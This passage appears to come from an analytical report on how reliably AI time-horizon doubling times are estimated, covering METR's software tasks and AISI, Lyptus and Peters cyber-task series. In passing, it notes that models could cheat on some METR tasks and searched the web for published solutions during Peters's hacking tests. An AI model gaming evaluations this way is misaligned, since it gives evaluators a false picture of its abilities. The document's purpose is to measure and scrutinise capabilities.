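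A long window makes the oldest models very influential. Going by the release dates that Ge and colleagues list for METR's 15 state-of-the-art models, GPT-2 and GPT-3 alone account for about two-thirds of Σ(x − x̄)². Their horizons are also among the least directly measured. GPT-2 could not run in METR's test software, so Kwa and colleagues assumed that it would fail every task in the two harder collections, as GPT-3 did. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested the closest substitute that OpenAI offered and plotted it at GPT-3's release date. The assumption about GPT-2 seems safe, and they found that removing its assumed failures made a negligible difference. Still, the precision of a six-year trend comes largely from two models that matter little to anyone worried about current attacks, and that precision is useful only if the growth rate stayed the same throughout.

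### Why a high R² proves little

Reports of a trend often quote R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. It is 0.97 in the invented series. Kwa and colleagues report values of 0.96 or higher, depending on the data and method, and Ge and colleagues quote 0.98.

These R² values are weak evidence for a constant doubling time, because almost any series that keeps rising will have a high R² when plotted against time. For example, six models, again three months apart, might have base-2 log horizons of 0, 1.2, 2.2, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.0. Progress is slowing, with the doubling time rising from 2.5 months at the start to 7.5 months at the end. A straight line through these points gives a doubling time of 3.75 months, half the latest value. Yet R² is 0.97, very slightly higher than for the invented series that does follow a line.

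R² also depends on the length of the window. With the slope and scatter of the worked example, it would be about 0.88 over seven and a half months and 0.99 over thirty months. The trend would be equally steady in both cases, but the total rise would be larger relative to the scatter over the longer window.

Ge and colleagues showed that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, can also fit the horizons of METR's 15 frontier models. Growth on their fitted curve began to slow in June 2025. The sigmoid came closer to the measured horizons than METR's exponential did, but this comparison favours the sigmoid because it was fitted directly to the horizons, while METR fitted the exponential to their logarithms. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues presented the sigmoid as a plausible alternative and did not rule out continued exponential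 growth.

The sigmoid soon failed as a forecast. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. Doubling these figures puts the ceiling probably between three and five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, since corrected to 12 hours. But nobody could have rejected the sigmoid from its fit to the earlier models.

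### Errors that the models share

The textbook standard error assumes that the models' distances from the line are independent. This is doubtful when all the models attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks. Much of that arises because every model does better on short tasks, but the correlation was still 0.40 after they allowed for task length. Some tasks are unusually hard for AI systems in general, given how long they take people.

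Shared errors distort the doubling time only if they affect some horizons more than others. In the worked example, suppose that a flaw in the long tasks adds nothing to the first model's log horizon but 0.6 to the last model's, which makes the last horizon about 50% too long. If the error grows steadily in between, the slope rises from 0.242 to 0.282 and the doubling time falls from 4.1 to 3.5 months. The six differences from the line and the standard error do not change. The textbook interval is calculated only from the scatter around the line, so it does not reflect this kind of error.

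Redrawing the tasks can reveal some of the uncertainty in the trend. After each redraw, the hierarchical bootstrap also fits a new line through the horizons. For their 2019 to 2025 series, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. This is equivalent to growth of 3.3 times a year, with a range from 2.8 to 4.4. Using 80% horizons instead gave 213 days, so the choice of reliability level made almost no difference to the doubling time.

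This uncertainty is hard to judge from the error bars on METR's chart. METR (2026) calculates each model's interval from a separate redraw, so the bars do not show that an unlucky set of tasks would move many of the horizons in the same direction. METR's note on limitations says the error bars for comparing two models should be a bit smaller than the individual ones suggest.

#### Two intervals for METR's original trend

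A textbook interval for the same trend can be worked out roughly from R². For a straight-line fit to n models,

b / SE(b) = √(R²(n − 2)/(1 − R²)).

The paper gives the number of frontier models as 11 in some places and 13 in others. With 11 models and an R² of 0.98, the slope is 21 times its standard error. With nine degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the slope, which is about 11% of the slope. With an R² of 0.96, this margin is about 15%.

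| Method | What varies | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook regression, R² = 0.98 | Scatter of models around the line | 191 to 238 days |
| Textbook regression, R² = 0.96 | Scatter of models around the line | 184 to 251 days |
| Redrawing tasks (Kwa and colleagues) | Task families, tasks and attempts | 171 to 249 days |

The intervals are fairly similar, but they reflect different sources of uncertainty. The regression interval shows how much the slope might change with other models on the same tasks, while the bootstrap interval shows how much it might change with the same models on other tasks. METR describes its interval as the range to expect from an entirely new set of tasks.

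The full uncertainty is therefore probably wider than either interval alone. If the two sources of error were independent, together they would give a margin of about 22% to 25%, compared with the 19% that Kwa and colleagues report. The true figure may be a little lower, since the choice of tasks causes some of the scatter around the line. In a separate check on when horizons would reach one month, Kwa and colleagues also redrew the models, added noise to the human times and varied the settings of the analysis. The redraws of tasks and attempts still contributed most of the uncertainty, which suggests that the published interval for this series captures most of it.

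### Related models and chosen windows

Neither interval properly accounts for the dependence between AI models. Of the 15 state-of-the-art models that Ge and colleagues list, 11 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from xAI. The list includes two versions of GPT-4, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both o1-preview and o1, which followed it three months later. A developer's successive models share data and training methods, so if one is above the trend, the next probably will be too. Fifteen such models therefore provide less information about the trend than 15 unrelated ones would. In a long series, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors would make the true standard error about 1.7 times the value calculated by assuming independent errors. Redrawing models one at a time does not solve the problem, because it treats closely related models as independent.

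The choice of fit window is harder to account for. In the worked example, the model at month 6 is the furthest below the line. An analyst who looked at the chart and decided that a new trend began there would fit the last four models and get a doubling time of 3.6 months. Fitting the four models from month 3 to month 12 gives 4.7 months. The interval for the last four models runs from 2 to 16 months, so the 3.6-month estimate is very imprecise. But the formula for this interval assumes that the analyst fixed the window before seeing the data, so it doesn't account for the other starting dates they could have picked.

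METR's own early work shows how much a fitted doubling time can depend on the release dates of the models included. Kwa and colleagues first fitted a trend to models released from 2023 onwards and found that horizons doubled about every six months. When they used only models from 2024, the doubling time was about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. They then added the single-step tasks, which extended the series back to 2019 and produced the 212-day figure.

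The longer series did not settle whether progress had sped up. Kwa and colleagues had only six models from 2024 and 2025 and said they were much less confident in the trend for those years. *METR Time Horizons* later put the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. A shorter doubling time in a recent window could reflect a real change of pace or the choice of start date. Kwa and colleagues recommended using change-point analysis to test for a change in slope if growth continued to outpace the older trend.

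## How stable the fitted rate is

A doubling time with a narrow confidence interval is precise, but it may not be stable. It is stable if it changes little when an analyst drops a model, starts the fit at another date, replaces some of the tasks, or runs the models with different software.

The slowing series used earlier to show the weakness of R² has base-2 log horizons of 0, 1.2, 2.2, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.0. A straight line through all six models gives a doubling time of 3.75 months, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 5.0 months. But the first three models alone give 2.7 months, and the last three give 6 months. Both fall outside the interval because its formula assumes a constant rate. A planner who saw only the interval would not know that progress had already slowed.

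### Dropping a model

The simplest test is to leave out each model in turn and refit the line. If e is a model's vertical distance from the line, leaving it out changes the slope b by

−(x − x̄)e / [(1 − w) Σ(x − x̄)²], where w = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)².

A model therefore has a large influence only if its release date is far from the average and its horizon is far from the fitted line. In the worked example, where six models gave a doubling time of 4.1 months, leaving out any one model gives between 3.9 and 4.5 months. Leaving out the last model changes the estimate most. Leaving out the first hardly changes it, because that model lies almost exactly on the line, although it is just as far from the average date. AISI also tests its cyber estimates by leaving out one model at a time.

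In real series, the last model is often the one evaluators have measured least well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The original GPT-4, released about 35 months earlier, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. A line through these two models alone gives a doubling time of 138 days using the 12-hour estimate, 163 days using 5.3 hours, and 104 days using 66 hours. Including the models in between, as a full fit does, would narrow this range but not eliminate it.

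Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, ran a more elaborate version of the test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to METR's horizons and three other measures of capability. It found which curve best predicted results up to six months ahead, then dropped data points to see whether a different curve would come out best. For each measure, several curves that bend upwards did about as well as the best one. Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, but that it could not determine a precise rate.

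Epoch AI also chose its data points in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, either holding the record level until the next record or drawing a line between consecutive records. Drawing a line keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. All four methods led to the same broad conclusions, so the evidence for a speed-up does not depend on one definition of the frontier.

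### Moving the fit window

The fitted doubling time depends far more on the start date than on any single model. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024, and 210 days historically. Before adding the single-step tasks, Kwa and colleagues had estimated about three months from 2024 models alone, which is about half of Greenblatt's figure for 2024. One year contains only a handful of frontier models, so a one-year estimate depends heavily on which of them come first and last.

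Some of the variation between windows probably reflects a real change. On the three measures that sped up, Epoch AI got the best predictions by fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A window that begins in 2023 includes both groups, so its fitted rate depends on how many of each it contains. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models. These results don't establish whether the faster rate will last.

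### Replacing tasks

METR's January 2026 revision shows how changing the tasks affects the fitted rate. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, that had passed its quality checks since the original paper. It removed 15 tasks and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty, or models could easily cheat. This raised the total from 170 tasks to 228, about two-thirds of them from the old set. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

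| Models in the fit | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (interval 162 to 223) | 196 days, using old horizons for the three oldest models |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models released since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, raising the yearly growth factor for horizons from 4.6 to 6.9. The fitted rate depends even more on the start date than on the tasks. On the new set, the yearly growth factor is 3.6 for models released since 2019, 6.9 for those since 2023, and 17 for those since 2024.

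The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused some of the data. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so METR kept their old horizons. These three models were released earliest, so they strongly influence the slope. The new long-run line fits its points slightly worse than the old one did.

#### Why old models matter as much as new ones

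METR's lower estimates for old models raised the fitted rate since 2023 as much as the newest models' better results on the new tasks did. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the original GPT-4's fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. These changes are almost the same size on a logarithmic scale, since each is a factor of about 1.55, or 0.63 of a doubling.

The effect is easy to see in a line through these two models alone, which came out about 29 months apart.

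| Horizons used | Doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Both old | 188 days |
| GPT-5 revised, GPT-4 old | 165 days |
| GPT-4 revised, GPT-5 old | 165 days |
| Both revised | 148 days |

The horizon estimate for a later version of GPT-4 fell even further, by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, a change of more than one doubling. A published doubling time can get shorter because evaluators raised the horizons of new models or because they lowered those of old ones. It is worth checking which happened, since results from new models may be evidence about the current pace, while a correction to GPT-4 only changes the estimate for 2023.

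#### Whether the new rate is better

The larger set gives narrower intervals, largely because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the original 14, so the share that relies on an estimated human time rose from 57% to 84%. The bootstrap treats these estimates as exact, so the narrower intervals don't account for errors in them.

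The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems because, as METR points out, that interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. Replacing only about a third of the tasks should usually change the result much less. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rules for choosing them. If so, 165 days and 131 days could both be right, for different mixes of work.

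Soon afterwards, the regularisation fix described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about six doublings apart, so a cut of that size to GPT-5's horizon would lengthen the doubling time between them by around 6%. This is small compared with the effect of changing tasks or dates.

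### Changing the software

In January METR also changed the software that gives a model its instructions, lets it use tools and records its answer. It replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source system developed by AISI. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both systems.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
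|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

A least-squares line through these five models gives a doubling time of 122 days with Vivaria and 105 days with Inspect. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, the only one of the five released before 2025. Lowering its horizon makes the line steeper, as lowering GPT-4's did.

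Some of this is due to variation between runs of the same model rather than to the software. METR compared average scores task by task and found that only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. Both are OpenAI models, and METR suspects that they were somewhat sensitive to how Vivaria prompted them and gave them tools. On the new tasks, METR tested three models with both systems and found differences of no more than three minutes. It attributes most of the January changes to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

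In a short series of results, a change in evaluation software can noticeably alter the fitted rate. Evaluators often can't rerun older models on the new software because developers have withdrawn them. If a series combines old results from one software system with new results from another, the slope partly reflects the difference between the two systems.

### The November 2026 update

The larger task set soon became too easy as well. METR called it nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR kept adding models to the chart until May, ending with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

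According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models with a horizon of about a working week, according to Faisal.

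The update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the January figures of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. It is therefore not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed since January. A proper comparison would fit the same models over the same dates on both task sets.

A working week is about 40 hours, but the longest tasks in the previous set took 30. The newest horizons therefore depend on the added tasks, while older models' horizons depend mainly on shorter ones. The doubling time is right only if human times are comparable across short and long tasks. Suppose horizons appear to double every 3.6 months for two years, which makes 6.7 doublings. If the human times for the long tasks are double what they should be, and only the latest model's horizon depends on them, there were actually 5.7 doublings, and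 the doubling time is 4.2 months.

Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty levels off between 2 and 30 minutes. If it also levels off somewhere above 30 hours, horizons would grow quickly there without a matching gain in ability, even if the human times were perfectly accurate.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at work that requires judgment, but results from a single date cannot show how fast they are improving at it. The doubling time for tasks with checkable answers may therefore not apply to such work.

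### Errors in the human times

The most recent evidence that the rate is robust comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR's standard analysis treats the human times as exact, but ErnestScribbler carried their uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons changed much more than the fitted rate. If everyone METR timed were faster or slower than typical by the usual difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the smaller increase applied to the oldest models and the larger to the newest, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth across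 the whole series.

An error in the level still matters to a planner because it changes the estimated date when models reach a given horizon. With a doubling time of 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves that date by about five months.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is far more critical of the human times. For the original paper, METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. It recruited the participants mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so they could earn more by working slowly. They also started without prior context. Witkin concludes that the recorded times are too long and that proper confidence intervals for them would be "enormous".

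In the reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans widened the intervals for the horizons by only 14%. Random errors in these times partly cancel out across many tasks. But if METR timed the wrong kind of people, the times could all be too long or all be too short, and the calculation can't detect that.

#### When the rate is wrong too

If all human times are too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. Witkin argues that the factor is probably larger for long tasks. There is a limit to how quickly anyone can do a very short task, but a specialist might finish a long one in a fraction of the recorded time. This would inflate the newest models' horizons more than those of older models and make progress look faster than it was.

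If recorded task times are accurate for one-minute tasks but become steadily more inflated with each doubling of task length, the fitted doubling times will be too short. A task recorded as taking eight hours appears 8.9 doublings longer than a one-minute task. If a suitable expert would really take two hours, the true difference is only 6.9 doublings, and every fitted doubling time must be multiplied by 8.9/6.9, or about 1.29.

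| Error in the recorded time of an eight-hour task | Corrected doubling time, starting from 131 days |
|---|---|
| None | 131 days |
| Twice as long as it should be | 147 days |
| 4 times as long | 169 days |
| 10 times as long | 209 days |

These errors are large but not absurd, given that METR's own staff fixed problems in their code 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors did. They would slow the measured trend considerably, but horizons would still grow exponentially. The reanalysis does not rule them out, because nobody has measured how the gap between METR's contractors and specialists changes with task length.

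Other evidence suggests faster growth. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on many tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as evidence that the recorded times are inflated. This overhead takes up a smaller share of a long task, so it inflates early models' horizons more than recent ones. If a model with a recorded horizon of 10 minutes should have had one of 5, the rise from there to several hours includes one more doubling than was recorded.

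ErnestScribbler identifies another possible bias and has asked METR for the data to test it. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks. The newest models' estimated horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Public tasks and narrow coverage

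Models may also have seen some of the answers. According to Witkin, about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. Eleven of them had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. The fitted rate would be too fast if newer models had memorised more answers, but if every model gained equally, only the estimated level of capability would be wrong.

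METR's test with private tasks gives a rough idea of how much public answers could affect the fitted rate. On a line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 40% cut to Opus 4.6's horizon lengthens the doubling time from 138 to 152 days. Including other models in the fit would make the change smaller. METR also found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the public tasks, so public answers are probably a minor source of error in the rate.

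METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. A program can score them, they rarely involve other people, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for these and other kinds of "messiness", and Witkin notes that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. This is mainly an objection to the estimated level of capability rather than its growth rate, because a low success rate can still rise quickly. Kwa and colleagues found similar but noisier trends when they refitted the line to subsets of their tasks.

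Defenders of METR's trend also point to exponential growth on other tests. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin argues that these tests are not independent evidence, because many rely on guesses about how long the tasks take humans and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems, but with a shorter doubling time than on their own tasks. They attributed the difference to the way annotators had estimated the human times. If they are right, the method of estimating human times can change the rate as well as the level.

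## Doubling times measured on cyber tasks

Researchers have fitted far fewer doubling times to hacking tasks than to software tasks. AISI has published two, Lyptus Research two, and the software engineer Sean Peters one. They range from 4.7 months, at which horizons grow almost sixfold in a year, to 9.8 months, at which they little more than double. Much of this spread comes from the researchers' choices of dates and tasks. All five fits leave out the models released from April 2026 onwards, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded.

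### AISI's two estimates

AISI measures time horizons on its narrow cyber suite, a private collection of self-contained tasks. The tasks test skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models.

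| Level | Experience that people typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI's first estimate, from November 2025, appeared in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI also got eight months when it used 80% horizons. It called eight months an "estimated upper bound", so progress may have been faster. Experts estimated how long the tasks would take humans.

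AISI's second estimate, in February 2026, focused on 80% horizons and allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI had timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. For models released since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged, the doubling time was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model changed this to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a single model, but this test keeps the same tasks and human times, so it can't reveal errors in either.

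The two estimates cover different periods, so they don't show that progress almost doubled in speed between November and February. The first covers models going back to 2023, while the second starts in late 2024. If growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, a fit that starts at that point will give a shorter doubling time even if the growth rate hasn't changed since.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. It noted that its doubling time of 4.7 months was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results for a similar period.

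AISI's latest published doubling time appears to be the one from February. In July it compared freely downloadable models with closed ones by their average success rates, and in December it reported results from a simulated network.

### From Peters's study to Lyptus Research

In June 2025, Peters applied METR's method to hacking in a self-funded project, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). The project used 552 tasks from five collections, ranging from single typed commands to problems from international hacking competitions. Most of the longer tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. Peters fitted the trend to seven frontier models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

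Each model had only one attempt at each task. On the capture-the-flag exercises, it could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times, depending on the collection. OpenAI's small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which Peters attributed mainly to chance. Peters also found models searching the web for published solutions and had to restrict their internet access.

The human completion times were the weakest part of the study. Peters was not a security professional and relied heavily on AI to estimate times for the longer tasks. For one collection, CyBench, Peters could use the time the first team took to solve each problem in the original competition. These were elite teams, so a typical professional would probably have taken longer.

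Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, set out a plan with Jack Payne to fix these problems by paying a professional to estimate human times, running each model three to five times, and adding two task collections based on vulnerabilities in real software. Miller (2026), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, describes a companion study in which people also attempted the tasks.

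The Lyptus study uses Peters's five collections and the two that Peters planned to add. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. Lyptus tested 15 models on 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for frontier models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours, both above the two trend lines.

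#### Why the long-run rates differ

Peters and Lyptus both start with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, yet Lyptus's long-run doubling time is almost twice as long. The oldest models probably explain much of the difference. In Peters's data, GPT-2's release date is 67 months before the newest model's. At one doubling every five months, that is 13.4 doublings, or about 11,000-fold growth. A line that reaches six minutes in mid-2025 must therefore start at about 0.03 seconds, although the shortest task takes 0.5 seconds. The Decoder reports that GPT-2's horizon in the Lyptus study was 30 seconds, and starting from that much higher point makes the line much flatter.

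The horizons of old models depend on the human completion times used for easy tasks, and those times seem to have changed a great deal. The table compares Peters's times with those in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the Lyptus study.

| Collection | Type of task | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Very short commands | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
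| NL2Bash | Turning a request in English into a command | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Exercises for beginners | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYUCTF | University competitions | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench | International competitions | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | Known flaws in real web applications | Not used | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
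| CyberGym | Memory errors in real software | Not used | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

Lyptus used fewer tasks, which could explain why the shortest times in each collection are longer, but not why the longest InterCode-CTF task takes 41 minutes instead of 10. At least some easy tasks must have received much longer human times, which would raise the horizons of weak models and slow the measured long-run growth.

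### Comparing the series

| | AISI | Lyptus Research | Peters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Private suite, 96 tasks by July 2026 | 291 tasks from seven collections | 552 tasks from five collections |
| Human times | Experts timed on over a third, estimates for the rest (February 2026) | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Mostly estimates made with AI help |
| Models | A small number of frontier models | 15 tested, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 tested, 7 in the fit |
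| Reliability level | 80% (also 50% in November 2025) | 50% | 50% |
| Limit per attempt | 2.5 million tokens (February 2026) | 2 million tokens | 15 or 25 uses of tools on capture-the-flag tasks |
| Doubling time | 8 months since 2023; 4.7 months since late 2024 | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 months since 2024 | 5 months since 2019 |

The choice of dates could account for most of the gap between the longer and shorter doubling times. Lyptus's doubling time was 42% shorter when it started the fit in 2024 instead of 2019, using the same tasks and testing method. AISI's doubling time fell by 41% between its November and February estimates. The February estimate's later start date may explain the entire fall, although AISI had also timed more experts by then.

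The reliability level probably matters much less. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability, and Kwa and colleagues also found almost the same doubling time at both levels.

The two recent estimates, 4.7 and 5.7 months, correspond to growth by factors of 5.9 and 4.3 per year. The periods they cover may again explain part of the difference. The Lyptus period includes Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which came out before reasoning models, while AISI's starts when reasoning models appeared. Each fit also uses so few models that chance could produce a gap this large.

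The mix of tasks could also affect measured doubling times. On METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Nobody has published the same test for these cyber tasks. If their difficulty levels off at different lengths than on METR's tasks, the cyber series and METR's could both be accurate and still show horizons rising quickly at different times, even for the same models.

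The series differ much more in the horizons themselves than in their doubling times. For mid-2025, AISI reported a 50% horizon of over an hour, while Peters reported six minutes. Peters tightly limited tool use and relied on the times of elite teams, both of which tend to shorten horizons. Combining Peters's six minutes with the three hours that Lyptus measured early the next year would suggest five doublings in about eight months, but most of them would come from the change of method.

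### When models pass every task

AISI's suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. This saturation affects the long tasks first because there are so few of them.

If a model passes even the longest tasks, the results show that its limit is beyond the length of those tasks, but not how far beyond. The table gives an example of a model that has passed six unrelated ten-hour tasks. The calculation uses the earlier formula with a slope of β = 0.6, the value used for Claude Opus 4.6.

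| True success rate on ten-hour tasks | Chance of passing all six | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 5% | 2.1 hours |
| 80% | 26% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 53% | 39 hours |
| 95% | 74% | 134 hours |
| 99% | 94% | About 2,100 hours |

Passing all six tasks would not be surprising at any success rate of 80% or higher. The corresponding 80% horizons range from ten hours to about a year of full-time work. Results on shorter tasks help narrow this range, but only if the success rate falls with task length in the same way above ten hours as below.

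The bootstrap shows this uncertainty as a very long upper error bar. Suppose a model always passes 97 of 100 unrelated tasks and always fails the other three. If 100 tasks are redrawn with replacement, the sample will include none of the three failed tasks about 5% of the time (0.97^100). These redraws contain only passes, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. A 95% interval cuts off only the top 2.5% of redraws, so its upper end is also infinite. The lower end is still useful because it comes from redraws in which the failed tasks appear more often.

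AISI can therefore be confident that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above its trend, but it doesn't know how far above, so the doubling time is very uncertain. Suppose one model has a horizon of 15 minutes and another, released 18 months later, has passed every task in the test. Horizons doubled every 3.6 months if the newer model's true horizon is 8 hours, and every 2.2 months if it is 80 hours. Only testing on longer tasks can determine which is right.

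### The token budget

How hard AISI's tasks look depends partly on how much text a model may read and write. AISI set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens and gave every model the same simple software for using tools. Without a limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate time horizons. The limit also allows comparisons between models, but it understates what they can do.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows that models can solve more tasks when given a larger token budget. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran models from November 2025 or earlier on their private cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

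Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each would add about five points. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is cheap for a security test.

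A later and larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), analysed results for ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, again with up to 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at that limit. Newer models solved more tasks, succeeded more consistently, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve.

Software tasks may benefit less than cyber tasks from larger token budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens improved the score by only 0.3 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues caution that other ways of using the extra tokens might have helped more. Still, a token limit could distort a comparison between cyber and software horizons.

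#### The effect on the doubling time

AISI found that extra tokens helped newer models more than older ones, so a fixed token limit probably makes growth look slower than it would with a larger budget. If a larger budget helped all models equally, the doubling time would not change.

The Lyptus study suggests how large this effect could be. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. This is almost 1.8 doublings, equal to about ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months. If the oldest model in a two-year series gained nothing from the larger budget, the newest gained 1.8 doublings, and the gain grew steadily in between, the doubling time would fall from 5.7 months to about 4.

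The figure of 10.5 hours is only a rough guide. The Lyptus summary lists no task longer than 6.8 hours, so the figure depends on extending the success curve beyond the data. Lyptus also reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, which gave the model another chance at them as well as more tokens.

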